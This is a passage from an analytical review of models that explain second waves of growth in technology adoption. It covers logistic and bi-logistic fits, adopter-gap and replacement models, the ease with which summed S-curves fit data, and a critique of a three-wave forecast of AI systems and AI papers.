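World population is a better test, and it goes against a fixed delay. Yukalov and colleagues thought that its growth over the past million years resembled their staircase. The steps usually identified in that history are toolmaking, farming and industry. Hundreds of thousands of years separate the first two, but only about ten thousand separate farming from industry, whereas the equation would space them evenly. Over shorter periods the steps are hard to see at all. Taagepera (2013), in *A world population growth model*, also lets population, technology and the Earth's carrying capacity interact. He notes that for 1,500 years up to 1900,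 the estimates fitted a smooth curve of the form

P(t) = a/(D − t)^M

The curve rises ever faster and would have reached infinity around 2000. People probably raised their own ceiling throughout that period, but the feedback appears as acceleration, without plateaus.

The later papers by Yukalov and colleagues extended the mathematics. The 2012 paper covers several species that raise or lower one another's ceilings, and classifies the conditions that lead to booms, crashes and extinction. Yukalov (2023), in *Selected Topics of Social Physics*, again presents ceilings that depend on population. He says the review was meant to include models that other surveys had not mentioned, so the equation had evidently not become a standard tool fourteen years after it appeared.

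Chihiro Watanabe and his co-workers came closer to technology. They argued that information technology differs from ordinary manufactured goods because its users and institutions help to shape what it can do. Watanabe, Kondo and colleagues (2003), in *Formation of IT features through interaction with institutional systems*, set out this view, and Watanabe, Kondo and colleagues (2004), in *Institutional Elasticity as a Significant Driver of IT Functionality Development*, contrasted such technology with refrigerators. A refrigerator does the same job however many people own one. A phone network attracts new services as it grows, and these bring in further users. Watanabe called this behaviour "self-propagating" and modelled it with a ceiling that climbs along a logistic curve, much as Meyer and Ausubel had done but without a base, K₁. The solution is

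N(t) = K/(1 + Ae^(−rt) + Be^(−st))

where K is the final ceiling, r is the growth rate of the technology and s is the growth rate of its ceiling. A and B depend on the starting levels. If both are positive, the percentage growth of this curve falls from beginning to end. Absolute growth may pause and pick up again, but percentage growth never recovers, so the formula cannot reproduce a second wave of the kind that Yule identified.

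Kuniko, Tou and colleagues (2019), in *Co-Evolutionary Coupling Between Captured and Uncaptured GDP Cycles*, fitted this formula to 500 information-technology companies, with research spending in place of time. A fixed ceiling gave a final level of 59.6 and an adjusted R² of 0.784. The moving ceiling gave a final level of 102.2 and an adjusted R² of 0.999, a fit that would be extraordinary for raw figures from 500 companies. All the data come from 2016, so they compare large companies with small ones and do not show any company's ceiling rising. Kuniko and colleagues also use a version of K = N/(1 − g/r) to measure a company's power to lift its own ceiling. Because the formula includes the growth rate g, fast growth produces a high ceiling by arithmetic, so a correlation between the two is not evidence that one causes the other.

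The most direct evidence on a single technology over time comes from Watanabe (2007), in *Hybrid Management of Technology*, which covers Japan's mobile phones from December 1995 to December 2006. The paper presents the dynamic ceiling, but it fits the phone data with the sum of two logistic curves and treats the second wave as a sign that new functions prolonged growth. The parameters give the following waves.

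| | Earlier wave | Later wave |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling, millions of subscribers | 35 | 65 |
| Midpoint | Autumn 1997 | Early 2002 |
| Characteristic time, years | 5 | 10 |

The adjusted R² is 0.999, but the data barely determine how the total divides between the waves. The reported t-value for the earlier ceiling is 2.25, which implies a 95% interval of about 5 to 66 million. The timing doesn't fit the proposed cause well either. The later wave had already reached 22% of its ceiling by February 1999, when NTT DoCoMo launched i-mode, the first of the mobile internet services that Watanabe marks on that wave. New functions may have prolonged the growth, but they cannot have started this wave. Growth also continued past the sum of the two ceilings, about 100 million, and Japan had 123 million mobile subscriptions by 2010, according to the International Telecommunication Union.

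Feedback can also work in reverse. Watanabe and Asgari studied 25 years of solar-cell development in Japan and warned of a vicious circle in which declining functionality weakens learning, so that both the technology's spread and its ceiling stagnate. Installations did fall after the government ended its main household subsidy in 2005. They rose sharply after 2012, when a new law guaranteed high prices for solar electricity. Past growth had helped make panels cheap enough for such a law to be affordable, but parliament's decision to pass it determined when the new wave began.

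## Explanation by unlike adopters and by replacement purchases

A series can also show a second wave of growth without a successor technology or a rising ceiling. The buyers may belong to groups that adopt at different times, or the first buyers may return to replace worn-out units.

How these explanations apply depends on whether the analyst plots cumulative adoption or annual sales. Cumulative adoption counts everyone who has bought the product at least once, while annual sales count all purchases in a single year, including replacements. If adoption follows one logistic curve, first purchases per year peak at the curve's midpoint and then fall. Sales can therefore fall while people are still adopting the product, and a later recovery may come from replacement purchases rather than new adopters.

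### Early buyers and the mainstream

In 1991 the consultant Geoffrey Moore argued that high-technology products sell first to enthusiasts, whose recommendations do little to persuade cautious mainstream buyers. Sales may therefore collapse once the enthusiasts, roughly the first 16% of buyers, have bought. Moore called the gap between the two groups the chasm and supported the idea with a few anecdotes.

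Goldenberg, Libai and Muller (2002), in *Riding the Saddle*, looked for a milder version in American consumer electronics. They defined a "saddle" as an initial peak in sales, followed by a fall of at least 10% (20% under a stricter definition) that lasts at least two years, and then sales above the old peak. Between a third and a half of the products had one. They also simulated individual buyers who influence one another. More than half the simulated products had a saddle when the early and mainstream groups hardly communicated, but fewer than 5% did when people communicated almost as much across the groups as within them.

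Goldenberg, Libai and colleagues (2006), in *Blazing Saddles*, replaced the simulation with two equations based on the Bass model. Let E be the number of early buyers who have adopted so far and M the number of mainstream buyers. Their ceilings are K₁ and K₂, which add up to K. Then

dE/dt = (p₁ + q₁E/K₁)(K₁ − E)

dM/dt = (q₂M/K + cE/K)(K₂ − M)

Here p₁ measures adoption without imitation, and q₁ and q₂ measure imitation within each group. The link c measures how strongly early buyers influence the mainstream, and if c were zero, no mainstream buyer would ever adopt.

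Suppose early buyers make up 16% of the market and mainstream buyers 84%, with p₁ = 0.02, q₁ = 0.75 and q₂ = 0.5, which are averages from *Blazing Saddles*. The table shows the result for two weak links, with all figures as percentages of the final market.

| Year | Adopters so far, c = 0.01 | Sales a year, c = 0.01 | Adopters so far, c = 0.001 | Sales a year, c = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.7 | 3.0 | 5.6 | 2.9 |
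| 6 | 12.0 | 2.8 | 11.6 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 16.2 | 1.6 | 14.9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 19.3 | 1.8 | 16.1 | 0.4 |
| 12 | 24.1 | 3.3 | 16.8 | 0.4 |
| 14 | 33.0 | 5.8 | 18.0 | 0.9 |
| 16 | 47.3 | 8.3 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 80.1 | 6.4 | 36.2 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 95.5 | 1.8 | 68.9 | 8.2 |

With c = 0.01, sales peak around year 5, fall by more than half by year 9 and return to the old peak in year 12. Cumulative adoption slows but still rises by a fifth between years 8 and 10. With c = 0.001, cumulative adoption plateaus at 16 to 18% of the market between years 10 and 14. A forecaster who fitted one logistic curve in year 12 would put the ceiling at about 17%, although the true ceiling is 100%.

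The weaker link delays mainstream adoption by about five and a half years. While mainstream adopters are few, their number grows exponentially at about 0.42 a year (q₂ multiplied by the mainstream's 84% share), so making up for a start one-tenth the size takes ln(10)/0.42 years.

A plateau in adoption thus requires a much weaker link than a dip in sales does. Goldenberg and colleagues estimated links between 0.02 and 0.23 for seven products. Their illustration uses a link of 0.07. With that value, sales dip by about 14% if one calculates in yearly steps, but only pause if one solves the equations continuously.

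Sales of six of the seven products dipped, and the fitted model reproduced the dip for four of them: personal computers, video recorders, video games and cordless phones. However, every unit sold counts as a new adopter in these fits. The two estimated ceilings for cordless phones add up to 572 million, about twice the population of the United States at the time, so many of the sales must have been replacements or second phones.

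### Influentials and imitators

Van den Bulte and Joshi (2005), in *New Product Diffusion with Influentials and Imitators*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2007, grouped buyers by what persuades them, whatever the date of their purchase. Influentials follow new developments themselves, while imitators respond only to other adopters. The rates at which the remaining members of each group adopt are

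h₁ = p₁ + q₁F₁

h₂ = q₂[wF₁ + (1 − w)F₂]

F₁ is the fraction of influentials who have already adopted, F₂ is the same fraction for imitators, and w is the weight that imitators give to influentials. If influentials make up a share θ of the market, total adoption is θF₁ + (1 − θ)F₂.

In one of their examples, θ is 15%, w is 1%, and sales have two clear humps. Sales can dip even if influentials ignore one another (q₁ = 0). The dip also ends without any change to the product, whereas Moore had advised companies to adapt their products for the mainstream.

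As w approaches zero, the imitators follow their own logistic curve. Total adoption is then the sum of two S-curves with ceilings of θ and 1 − θ, which is almost the bi-logistic model. Two waves in cumulative adoption can therefore come from two groups of people buying the same product.

Van den Bulte and Joshi fitted the model to 33 series, including 19 music CDs and five high-technology products. Two of the high-technology series, home computers and CT scanners in small hospitals, had separate humps. In the scanner fit, w fell to 0.01%, the lowest value the procedure allowed. The influence that should connect the two waves was too weak to measure, so two unconnected groups would probably have fitted about as well.

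The Bass model's mean squared error was on average 96% higher than that of the two-group model. But a model in which p and q vary smoothly from buyer to buyer had an error only 2% higher than the two-group model's, so the series show that buyers differ but give little evidence that they fall into two groups.

The fits also show that independent adopters can adopt later than imitators. Van den Bulte and Joshi estimated that 82% of the doctors who adopted the antibiotic tetracycline did so independently. All the imitators had adopted by the eleventh month, and only independents adopted after that.

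### Other reasons for a dip in sales

*Getting a Grip on the Saddle* (Chandrasekaran and Tellis, 2011) compared gaps between adopter groups with recessions and bursts of patenting as causes of a temporary fall in sales. It used sales of ten household products in 19 countries. Of 156 product histories, 148 had a fall of at least 10% lasting two years or more, and 120 of those later regained their former peak. On average, the fall began nine years after sales took off, at a market penetration of about 30%. Sales dropped by 29% and took eight years to recover.

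That penetration is nearly twice the 16% at which Moore placed his chasm, but the 16% was only a convention. Chandrasekaran and Tellis cite Muller and Yogev (2006), who found that mainstream buyers began to outnumber early ones at anywhere from 3 to 33% of the market, depending on the product.

Gaps between adopters helped to explain the saddles in computers, video recorders and similar goods, but not in kitchen and laundry appliances, where recessions mattered instead. Patenting was associated with saddles in both categories. The test for gaps between adopters was indirect, though, because it checked whether a product's sales tended to fall at a similar penetration in different countries. That would also happen if a similar share of households in each country could afford the product at early prices.

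Replacement purchases probably contributed to the recoveries. Penetration averaged 31% when sales began to fall and 41% when sales returned to their earlier peak. The two averages cover slightly different sets of cases, but they suggest that only about a tenth of households bought for the first time during those eight years, which is few to account for the recovery in sales.

Interview evidence is also mixed. Goldenberg and colleagues interviewed 30 Israeli high-technology managers, 22 of whom had experienced a saddle, but only 11 attributed it to a gap between buyers. Others said that early "sales" are often trial units for laboratories or purchases by existing customers who find it awkward to refuse a supplier.

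### Growth rates that vary within a population

A population can also contain many types that differ only in how fast they grow. In the model that Kareva and Karev (2017), in *From Experiment to Theory*, use for this case, a type of size l with growth rate a follows

dl/dt = a·l·g(N)

where N is the total population and g(N) is a brake that all types share, such as 1 − N/K. Adding up the types gives

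dN/dt = āN·g(N)

dā/dt = V·g(N)

Here ā is the average growth rate and V is the variance of growth rates across the population. Fast-growing types make up a growing share of the total, so the average rises, and it rises faster when growth rates vary more.

A changing mixture of slow and fast growers can produce the same acceleration as people raising their own ceiling. If 99 units grow at 1% a year and one unit grows at 10%, with no limit on either, the total grows at 1.1% a year at first, 5.3% after 50 years and 9.9% after 100, although neither type's growth rate has changed. With a suitable spread of growth rates, the total follows N(0)/(1 − st)^k, where t is time and s and k describe the spread. Taagepera fitted a curve of this form to world population.

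Once the fastest type dominates, growth becomes exponential, and eventually the ceiling stops it. Kareva and Karev also describe types that share a limited resource, each growing in proportion to its share of the total. In this version, growth starts out exponential, becomes linear, and then levels off.

These phases appear in both the total and its yearly increase, but they are all part of one rise. A shared ceiling cannot produce a plateau followed by a second wave, because all types stop growing together as N approaches K, and the mixture then stops changing too. That pattern requires groups with separate limits or different starting dates, as with hybrid corn in Iowa and Georgia.

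Kareva and Karev go further and infer from the best-fitting curve whether a population is mixed. This inference calls for caution because they also prove that many types, each following a Gompertz curve, can add up to an exact logistic, so a logistic total is compatible with both a uniform population and a very mixed one. The best fit can also be uncertain. For one series on lung tumours, they preferred the logistic curve, while the researchers who had published the data preferred the Gompertz. None of their data concern technologies.

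### Units that wear out

When a product lasts for years, its sales combine first purchases with replacements. Le Bihan, Lapi and Halloy (2025), in *Modeling Technological Deployment and Renewal*, assume that the stock in use, S, follows one logistic curve and then stays at its ceiling because owners replace every unit that fails. Production P must therefore be

P(t) = dS/dt + ∫₀^∞ P(t − u)φ(u) du

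The derivative is the production that enlarges the stock. The integral adds up the replacements, with φ(u) giving the distribution of lifetimes u.

Suppose the stock has a ceiling of 100 units and a characteristic time of ten years, and every unit lasts exactly 20 years.

| Years after the midpoint | Units in use | Sales a year | Cumulative sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| 0 | 50 | 11 | 50 |
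| 5 | 90 | 4 | 90 |
| 10 | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| 15 | 100 | 4 | 110 |
| 20 | 100 | 11 | 150 |
| 30 | 100 | 1 | 200 |

Sales have a second peak as high as the first, and cumulative sales rise in equal logistic waves, but the number of units in use has only one wave. An analyst who treats cumulative sales as adoption would find a second wave of 100 units, all of them replacements. An analyst could make the same mistake with the later rise in colour television sales.

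Real lifetimes vary, which spreads out the replacements. If lifetimes in this example have a standard deviation of four years, the second peak is about a third lower than the first. Later peaks are lower still, and sales settle at five units a year.

Sales overshoot their long-run level if the stock grows quickly relative to the lifetime of a unit. First purchases peak at rK/4 a year, while a stable stock with an average lifetime of L needs K/L replacements a year. The peak is therefore certain to exceed the long-run level if 1/r is less than L/4. Some units also need replacing by the midpoint, which adds to the peak and raises the threshold for 1/r to between 0.27L and 0.34L, depending on how lifetimes vary. Equivalently, production overshoots and then oscillates if the characteristic time is shorter than about 1.2 to 1.5 lifetimes, or if owners install more than 60 to 70% of the final stock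 within one lifetime. If deployment is slower, production rises smoothly to its long-run level.

Le Bihan and colleagues illustrate the two cases with nuclear power and smartphones. The world's nuclear capacity had a characteristic time of 19 years, well below an assumed lifetime of 50. On the fitted curve, new capacity peaked at about 21 gigawatts a year, almost three times the 7 gigawatts a year needed for renewal. Smartphones spread faster, with a characteristic time of 11 years, but each lasts only about 3.7 years. Their deployment was therefore slow relative to their lifetime, and sales rose to a plateau without a large overshoot.

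So far the nuclear data test only part of the model. Any completed S-curve implies a fall in construction like the one of almost 90% between 1982 and the 2000s. The model's distinctive prediction is a later wave of replacements, but most reactors are too young to have needed replacing, and operators can postpone replacement by refurbishing old plants. For smartphones, Le Bihan and colleagues chose the lifetime partly because it matched the sales figures, and they had to count second-hand phones as new production to match the recent plateau. The replacement arithmetic is sound, but these cases illustrate the model more than they independently test it.

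### Growth that begins as a power law

A logistic curve grows almost exponentially at the start, but many new products do not. Jin and colleagues, in *Emergence of Scaling in Complex Substitutive Systems* (2017), studied 885 mobile handsets as people switched from one model to another. Of these handsets, 240 (27%) closely followed a power law in their first six months, in which the level is proportional to t^η, where t is the time since launch. Many cars, smartphone apps and scientific fields also fitted a power law better than an exponential.

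The proportional growth rate of a power law is η/t, so it falls from launch even if no ceiling is near. In a logistic model, that fall is the effect of a ceiling. The logistic curve that matches both today's growth rate and how quickly it is falling as the level rises has a ceiling of (1 + η) times today's level. Suppose η is 2 and a handset has 9,000 users after three months and 36,000 after six. The implied ceiling is 27,000 at three months and 108,000 at six. The number of users passes the first ceiling in the sixth month, and a forecaster who trusted it might announce a second wave, although neither users nor sales have stopped growing.

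The Fisher–Pry transform has a related problem. While a share is small, its transform nearly equals the share, so if the share follows a power law, the plot bends downwards from the start. A straight line through the earliest points is therefore misleading in the same way as one drawn below the bend that Marchetti and Nakicenovic saw in energy shares.

Most of the handsets failed the power-law test, and a new handset usually replaces a similar device. The periods are also short, except for scientific fields, where early growth covered 18 years. These results justify checking the launch phase before fitting a logistic curve to a new product, but they do not show that one fuel or industrial process begins to replace another in the same way.

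## Whether the data can tell the explanations apart

Forecasters usually support a multi-wave account by showing that it fits the series closely. But a sum of logistic curves can fit almost any rising series, and several explanations lead to the same sum, so a close fit does not show which explanation is correct.

### Why sums of logistic curves fit so easily

The multi-logistic model has the same form as a simple neural network, a program that adds up the outputs of many small units. Each unit multiplies its input by a weight, adds a constant and passes the result through an S-shaped function σ. If the only input is the date t, the network computes

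G(t) = α₁σ(w₁t + θ₁) + … + αₙσ(wₙt + θₙ)

When σ is the logistic function, each unit is a wave with ceiling α, growth rate w and midpoint −θ/w. Cybenko proved in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* (1989) that sums of these units can approximate any continuous function on a closed interval as closely as desired. The proof sets no limit on the number of units or the size of the weights, and it allows negative weights.

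Forecasters normally allow only positive ceilings, so their sums of logistic curves can only rise, but such sums can closely fit any rising series. One can divide the total rise into ten equal steps and place a very steep logistic curve at the date when the series passes the middle of each step. The sum of these curves differs from the series by at most about 5% of the total rise, whatever process produced the series. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, showed that for a broad class of functions, some sum of n sigmoidal units has an average squared error of at most c/n, where c depends on the function and the interval, so doubling the number of units halves the bound.

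These theorems do not guarantee that two or three waves will fit every series, so a good fit with few waves is some evidence about the shape of a series. It is much weaker evidence about the cause, and no evidence about the years after the last observation, because a sum of logistic waves always levels off eventually, even if the data came from an exponential.

Two waves can also look like a single lopsided process. Suppose growth follows a Gompertz curve with a ceiling of 100 and a rate b of 0.1 a year, and is fastest in year 0. An analyst in year 10 who draws a logistic curve through the values for years −10, 0 and 10 gets a ceiling of 77. The table shows what happens later.

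| Year | True level | Fitted logistic | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 0 | 37 | 37 | 0 |
| 10 | 69 | 69 | 0 |
| 20 | 87 | 76 | 11 |
| 30 | 95 | 77 | 18 |
| 50 | 99 | 77 | 22 |

The series came from a single process with a fixed ceiling, but the remainder looks like a new wave that begins around year 10. Adding a second logistic curve with a ceiling of 23, a midpoint in year 20 and a growth rate of 0.17 cuts the largest error from 23 to about 4, and fitting both curves together would reduce it further.

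Under Yule's rule, a clear recovery in percentage growth rules out a single Gompertz curve. The lack of a recovery does not rule out two waves, because two real waves that overlap can also produce percentage growth that only falls. An analyst who sees no recovery should at least try a single skewed curve, which needs three or four parameters instead of the six needed for two logistic curves.

### Three waves of artificial intelligence

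Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, applied the multi-logistic model to the cumulative number of notable AI systems, using 60 observations between 1950 and 2023. They chose three waves because histories of the field usually describe three booms separated by two slumps.

| Wave | Ceiling, systems | Midpoint | Characteristic time, years |
|---|---|---|---|
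| First | 15 | 1957 | 10 |
| Second | 63 | 1993 | 32 |
| Third | 1,665 | 2024 | 19 |

They concluded that AI was developing fastest around 2024 and that the current wave would fade around 2035–2040 without a theoretical breakthrough. They therefore considered it unlikely that AI would surpass people and then improve ever faster, a scenario called the "technological singularity", in the foreseeable future.

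The model's AIC was 168.55, far better than the scores of a single logistic curve (371), an exponential (444) and a polynomial (468). But a fifth candidate, a log-periodic equation, scored 168.88. *Note on log-periodic description of 2008 financial crash* (2010) writes it as

y(t) = A + B(t_c − t)^α [1 + C cos(ω ln(t_c − t) + φ)]

The power term makes an accelerating series steeper as the critical date t_c approaches. The cosine adds waves, and because it depends on the logarithm of the time remaining, each wave is shorter than the last by a constant factor, e^(2π/ω). If the factor is 2, peaks might fall 64, 32, 16 and 8 years before t_c.

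The equation comes from the physics of critical points, and some analysts use it to describe financial bubbles. Drożdż, Grümmer and colleagues found in *Log-periodic self-similarity* that a factor of 2 suited American share prices and gold. They acknowledged that theory did not supply the form of the waves. They also expected a stock market crash around 2025, larger than any before it, but the S&P 500 ended that year higher than it began.

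The log-periodic equation has seven parameters (A, B, C, α, ω, φ and t_c), and three logistic waves have nine. Jin and colleagues' formula also includes a base level, which would be a tenth parameter, but their printed errors give the score of 168.55 only if nine are counted.

An AIC gap of 0.33 means that the data support the multi-logistic model about 1.2 times as well as the log-periodic equation, which is too little to choose between them. AICc, the version for small samples, penalises the multi-logistic model's two extra parameters more heavily and puts the log-periodic equation ahead by 1.1 points. That ranking is not reliable either, because with seven parameters the log-periodic equation's printed error implies an AIC of 170.8 instead of 168.88, which puts the multi-logistic model ahead by 0.8 on AICc.

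The multi-logistic model did better than the log-periodic equation on the three subsets of the data. For systems from academia alone, it scored 87 against 157. The printed error for the log-periodic equation implies a score of about 125 instead, which is still much worse. The multi-logistic model led by five points for industry and six for collaborations between academia and industry.

Some of these differences may come from the search for parameters. A general-purpose program that searches for all seven parameters at once can easily stop at a poor solution. The 2010 note on the financial crash describes the fit as difficult and narrows the range of several parameters before the final search. *Universal Dynamics of Financial Bubbles in Isolated Markets* (2025) splits the cosine into a sine and a cosine term, so that the program can calculate four parameters directly and search for only three.

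Two models fit the complete seven-decade series about equally well but imply opposite futures. The three waves level off at 1,743 systems, while the log-periodic curve grows ever more steeply until its critical date. The three-wave fit is therefore not strong evidence against a singularity, since a model with a singularity built in fits about as well. A count of notable systems is also a poor measure of what AI can do, because one system may be far more capable than another.

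The forecast is also less precise than it appears. The range 2035–2040 is when the fitted curve flattens, not a margin of error. The formula Jin and colleagues give for their 95% bands is meant for a straight line. Applied to their data, it produces a margin of about three systems either way on a forecast of about 1,700 in 2040. The real uncertainty is much larger because the third wave had not reached its midpoint by the last observation.

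### Later counts of AI papers

As a cross-check on the forecast from AI systems, Jin and colleagues fitted single logistic curves to the cumulative number of AI papers on the preprint server arXiv from 2008 to 2023. In these fits, the total reaches its midpoint near the end of 2024, and they took this as confirmation. They drew similar support from curves for internet users and for transistors on graphics chips, which flatten after 2035. But a logistic curve always flattens, so a plateau in one fit does little to confirm the others.

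The ceiling for papers on language was 34,420. According to the fitted curve, about 20,400 of these had appeared by 2023, which left 14,000 for all later years, including about 3,100 for 2025. The server's listing for the subject, *Authors and titles for 2025*, has 23,690 entries for that year alone.

The two counts may not cover the same papers. Jin and colleagues do not explain how they selected theirs, and the listing may include papers filed mainly under another subject. But even if only 60% of the entries met their definition, the 2025 papers would have been enough to bring the total to the curve's ceiling, without counting any from 2024 or 2026.

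The machine-learning ceiling, 54,107 papers, is harder to check because the curve's midpoint is in 2025 and it predicts 40,000 more papers after 2023. But the curve also implies a maximum of about 6,300 new papers a year. *KnowMe Paper Radar* (2026) reports 114,533 computer science papers for January to October 2025, so machine learning would have supplied less than 5% of them, which is implausibly low for one of the largest subjects on the server.

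The rate of change gives a clearer result. Jin and colleagues' curve for all AI papers implies about 31,000 additions in each of 2025 and 2026, but computer science papers rose by 36.5% between the first ten months of 2025 and the same months of 2026. *KnowMe Paper Radar* also estimates that computer science output grew by 9.5% a year in 2020–2022 and 25.2% a year in 2023–2025. If a cumulative total is logistic, the percentage growth of its yearly additions falls from the start. Growth in computer science has risen instead, so the total for the whole field has not been following a logistic curve.

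AI tools that make papers easier to write probably account for part of the recent increase. Forecasters could call that increase a fourth wave, but if they add a wave whenever the count exceeds a predicted ceiling, no later count can refute the model.

### Growth speed as a harder test

Researchers studying children's growth faced the same problem in the 1970s, when some modelled height as the sum of two or three logistic curves. In *A Critical Analysis of the Double and Triple Logistic Growth Curves* (1978), M. El Lozy judged these models by how closely they matched growth velocity, in centimetres a year, as well as height.

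Growth velocity is a stricter test of a model than height, because height accumulates. Suppose a model estimates a child's height 1 cm too low at age nine and 1 cm too high at age ten. Both errors are below 1% of the child's height, but the model overstates that year's growth by 2 cm, when children of that age grow only about 5 or 6 cm a year.

A velocity curve can also show that a logistic curve is the wrong model for the process. Each logistic component speeds up until its midpoint, whereas babies grow fastest just after birth. A component with its midpoint at age one would still be speeding up during the first year, and this mismatch would be much easier to see in the velocity than in the height.

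The AI series is also cumulative, so the same check applies. At its fastest, in 1993, the second fitted wave adds 2.2 systems a year to a total of about 47. The model's average error is 3.4%, or 1.6 systems at that level. Errors of that size in neighbouring years could create or hide a hump in yearly growth. Peak growth in 1993 also fits the historical argument poorly, because the field's second slump is usually dated to the late 1980s and early 1990s. The academic series, with a midpoint in 1986, fits the argument better.

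Human growth also shows how outside evidence can distinguish between the explanations. Yukalov and colleagues list it among the stepwise processes that motivated their equation for a delayed ceiling. A height chart with one late spurt fits either a ceiling of that kind or a second process, but doctors can tell which is responsible by independently measuring the hormones that bring on puberty.

### What each explanation predicts

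More years of data on the total often won't distinguish the explanations. Successive product generations and unconnected groups of buyers can produce the same total, and a model whose ceiling can move freely can fit almost any series. To tell the explanations apart, an analyst has to break the total into parts or measure something other than the total.

| Explanation | Distinctive prediction | Data that could test it |
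|---|---|---|
| Separate technologies | An identifiable successor supplies the new growth while the old technology's own series flattens or falls | Sales or performance records for each technology |
| Ceiling raised from outside | A separately measured limit rises first, and the series follows | Network coverage, grid capacity, number of suitable buildings |
| Ceiling raised by past growth | Waves come at nearly equal intervals, and each is the same multiple of the one before | At least four waves, and records of what past growth paid for |
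| Unlike adopters | A different group makes its first purchases of the same product | Buyers' location, income, occupation and date of first purchase |
| Replacement purchases | Sales rise again about one product lifetime later, but the number of units in use does not | Registrations, scrappage records, age of equipment |
| One lopsided curve | Percentage growth never recovers | Yearly growth, and forecasts tested on later observations |

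The ceiling must be measured independently of the series' growth, for example with a map of mobile coverage or a survey of houses with enough space for a heat pump. The order of events also matters, because if operators extend coverage only after subscriptions have started to rise again, the extension cannot have started the wave.

Often the data will show that several causes each produced part of a wave. Suppose yearly sales of heat pumps level off at 100,000 and later rise to 200,000, and installers record who bought each pump.

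| Type of purchase | Before the rise | After the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement of an old heat pump | 10,000 | 80,000 |
| First purchase, house | 90,000 | 80,000 |
| First purchase, flat | 0 | 40,000 |

Replacements account for 70,000 of the increase and flats for 40,000, while first purchases for houses fall by 10,000. A bi-logistic fit would show these changes together as a single second wave. If flats became suitable only when manufacturers introduced a quieter model, technology also contributed, and sales by model would help show how much.

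### The delayed ceiling and the chip waves

Few technologies have had enough waves to test the delayed ceiling. Burg and Ausubel fitted six waves to chip density, which is enough to try. The calculation below is only an illustration, because it depends on those waves being real and their fitted parameters being correct.

If the delay is fixed, the midpoints should be evenly spaced and each ceiling should be about b times the one before.

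| Waves | Years between midpoints | Later ceiling divided by earlier |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 6 | 19 |
| B to C | 8 | 8 |
| C to D | 11 | 11 |
| D to E | 8 | 18 |
| E to F | 9 | 16 |

(These ratios use the corrected ceiling for wave E. The printed one would change the last two to 22 and 13.)

The waves are only roughly regular, and a strictly fixed delay does not match the dates. The average interval between waves is 8.4 years, and the typical ratio is about 14. The difference between intervals of 6 and 11 years is too large to be fitting error, because the published uncertainty in the midpoints is only about a year either way.

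The rough regularity is also partly a result of the method. Burg and Ausubel looked for a steep rise across three yearly observations, followed by at least four nearly flat years, so two waves could hardly be less than six years apart. If new waves arrived at random after those six years, and the average interval were still 8.4 years, the intervals would have a standard deviation of about 2.4 years. The observed standard deviation is 1.8 years, but five intervals are too few to tell whether the difference is more than chance.

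The flat periods are harder to reproduce with the delay equation. In the fitted history, growth is negligible for at least three years after each wave. The average chip wave has a characteristic time of six years, which corresponds to a growth rate r of 0.73. With that rate, a delay of 6.9 years, b = 15 and no fixed part in the ceiling, the equation gives a new wave every eight or nine years. If the series starts flat, growth slows to about 6% a year after the first wave but only to about 20% after the second, and it slows even less after later waves.

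The pattern can also be extended beyond the data, which end in 2013. If the midpoints stay equally spaced and the ceilings keep rising by a constant ratio, the next two waves have midpoints around 2016 and 2025 and ceilings near 120 million and 1.7 billion transistors per square millimetre. The first ceiling was reasonable, since Apple's M1 processor of 2020 had 16 billion transistors on about 120 square millimetres, or 133 million per square millimetre. The second was far too high. The pattern implied a density of about a billion per square millimetre in 2025, when the densest processors on sale had a few hundred million at most.

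If b fell because of diminishing returns, the equation could still hold, but the earlier ceilings would no longer determine the next one. A better test would be to check the proposed cause against chipmakers' accounts. If earlier growth paid for each new manufacturing process, the accounts should show that the money came mainly from products whose density was typical of about seven years before. If they don't, waves eight or nine years apart could equally reflect how long it takes to develop a process and build the factories for it.
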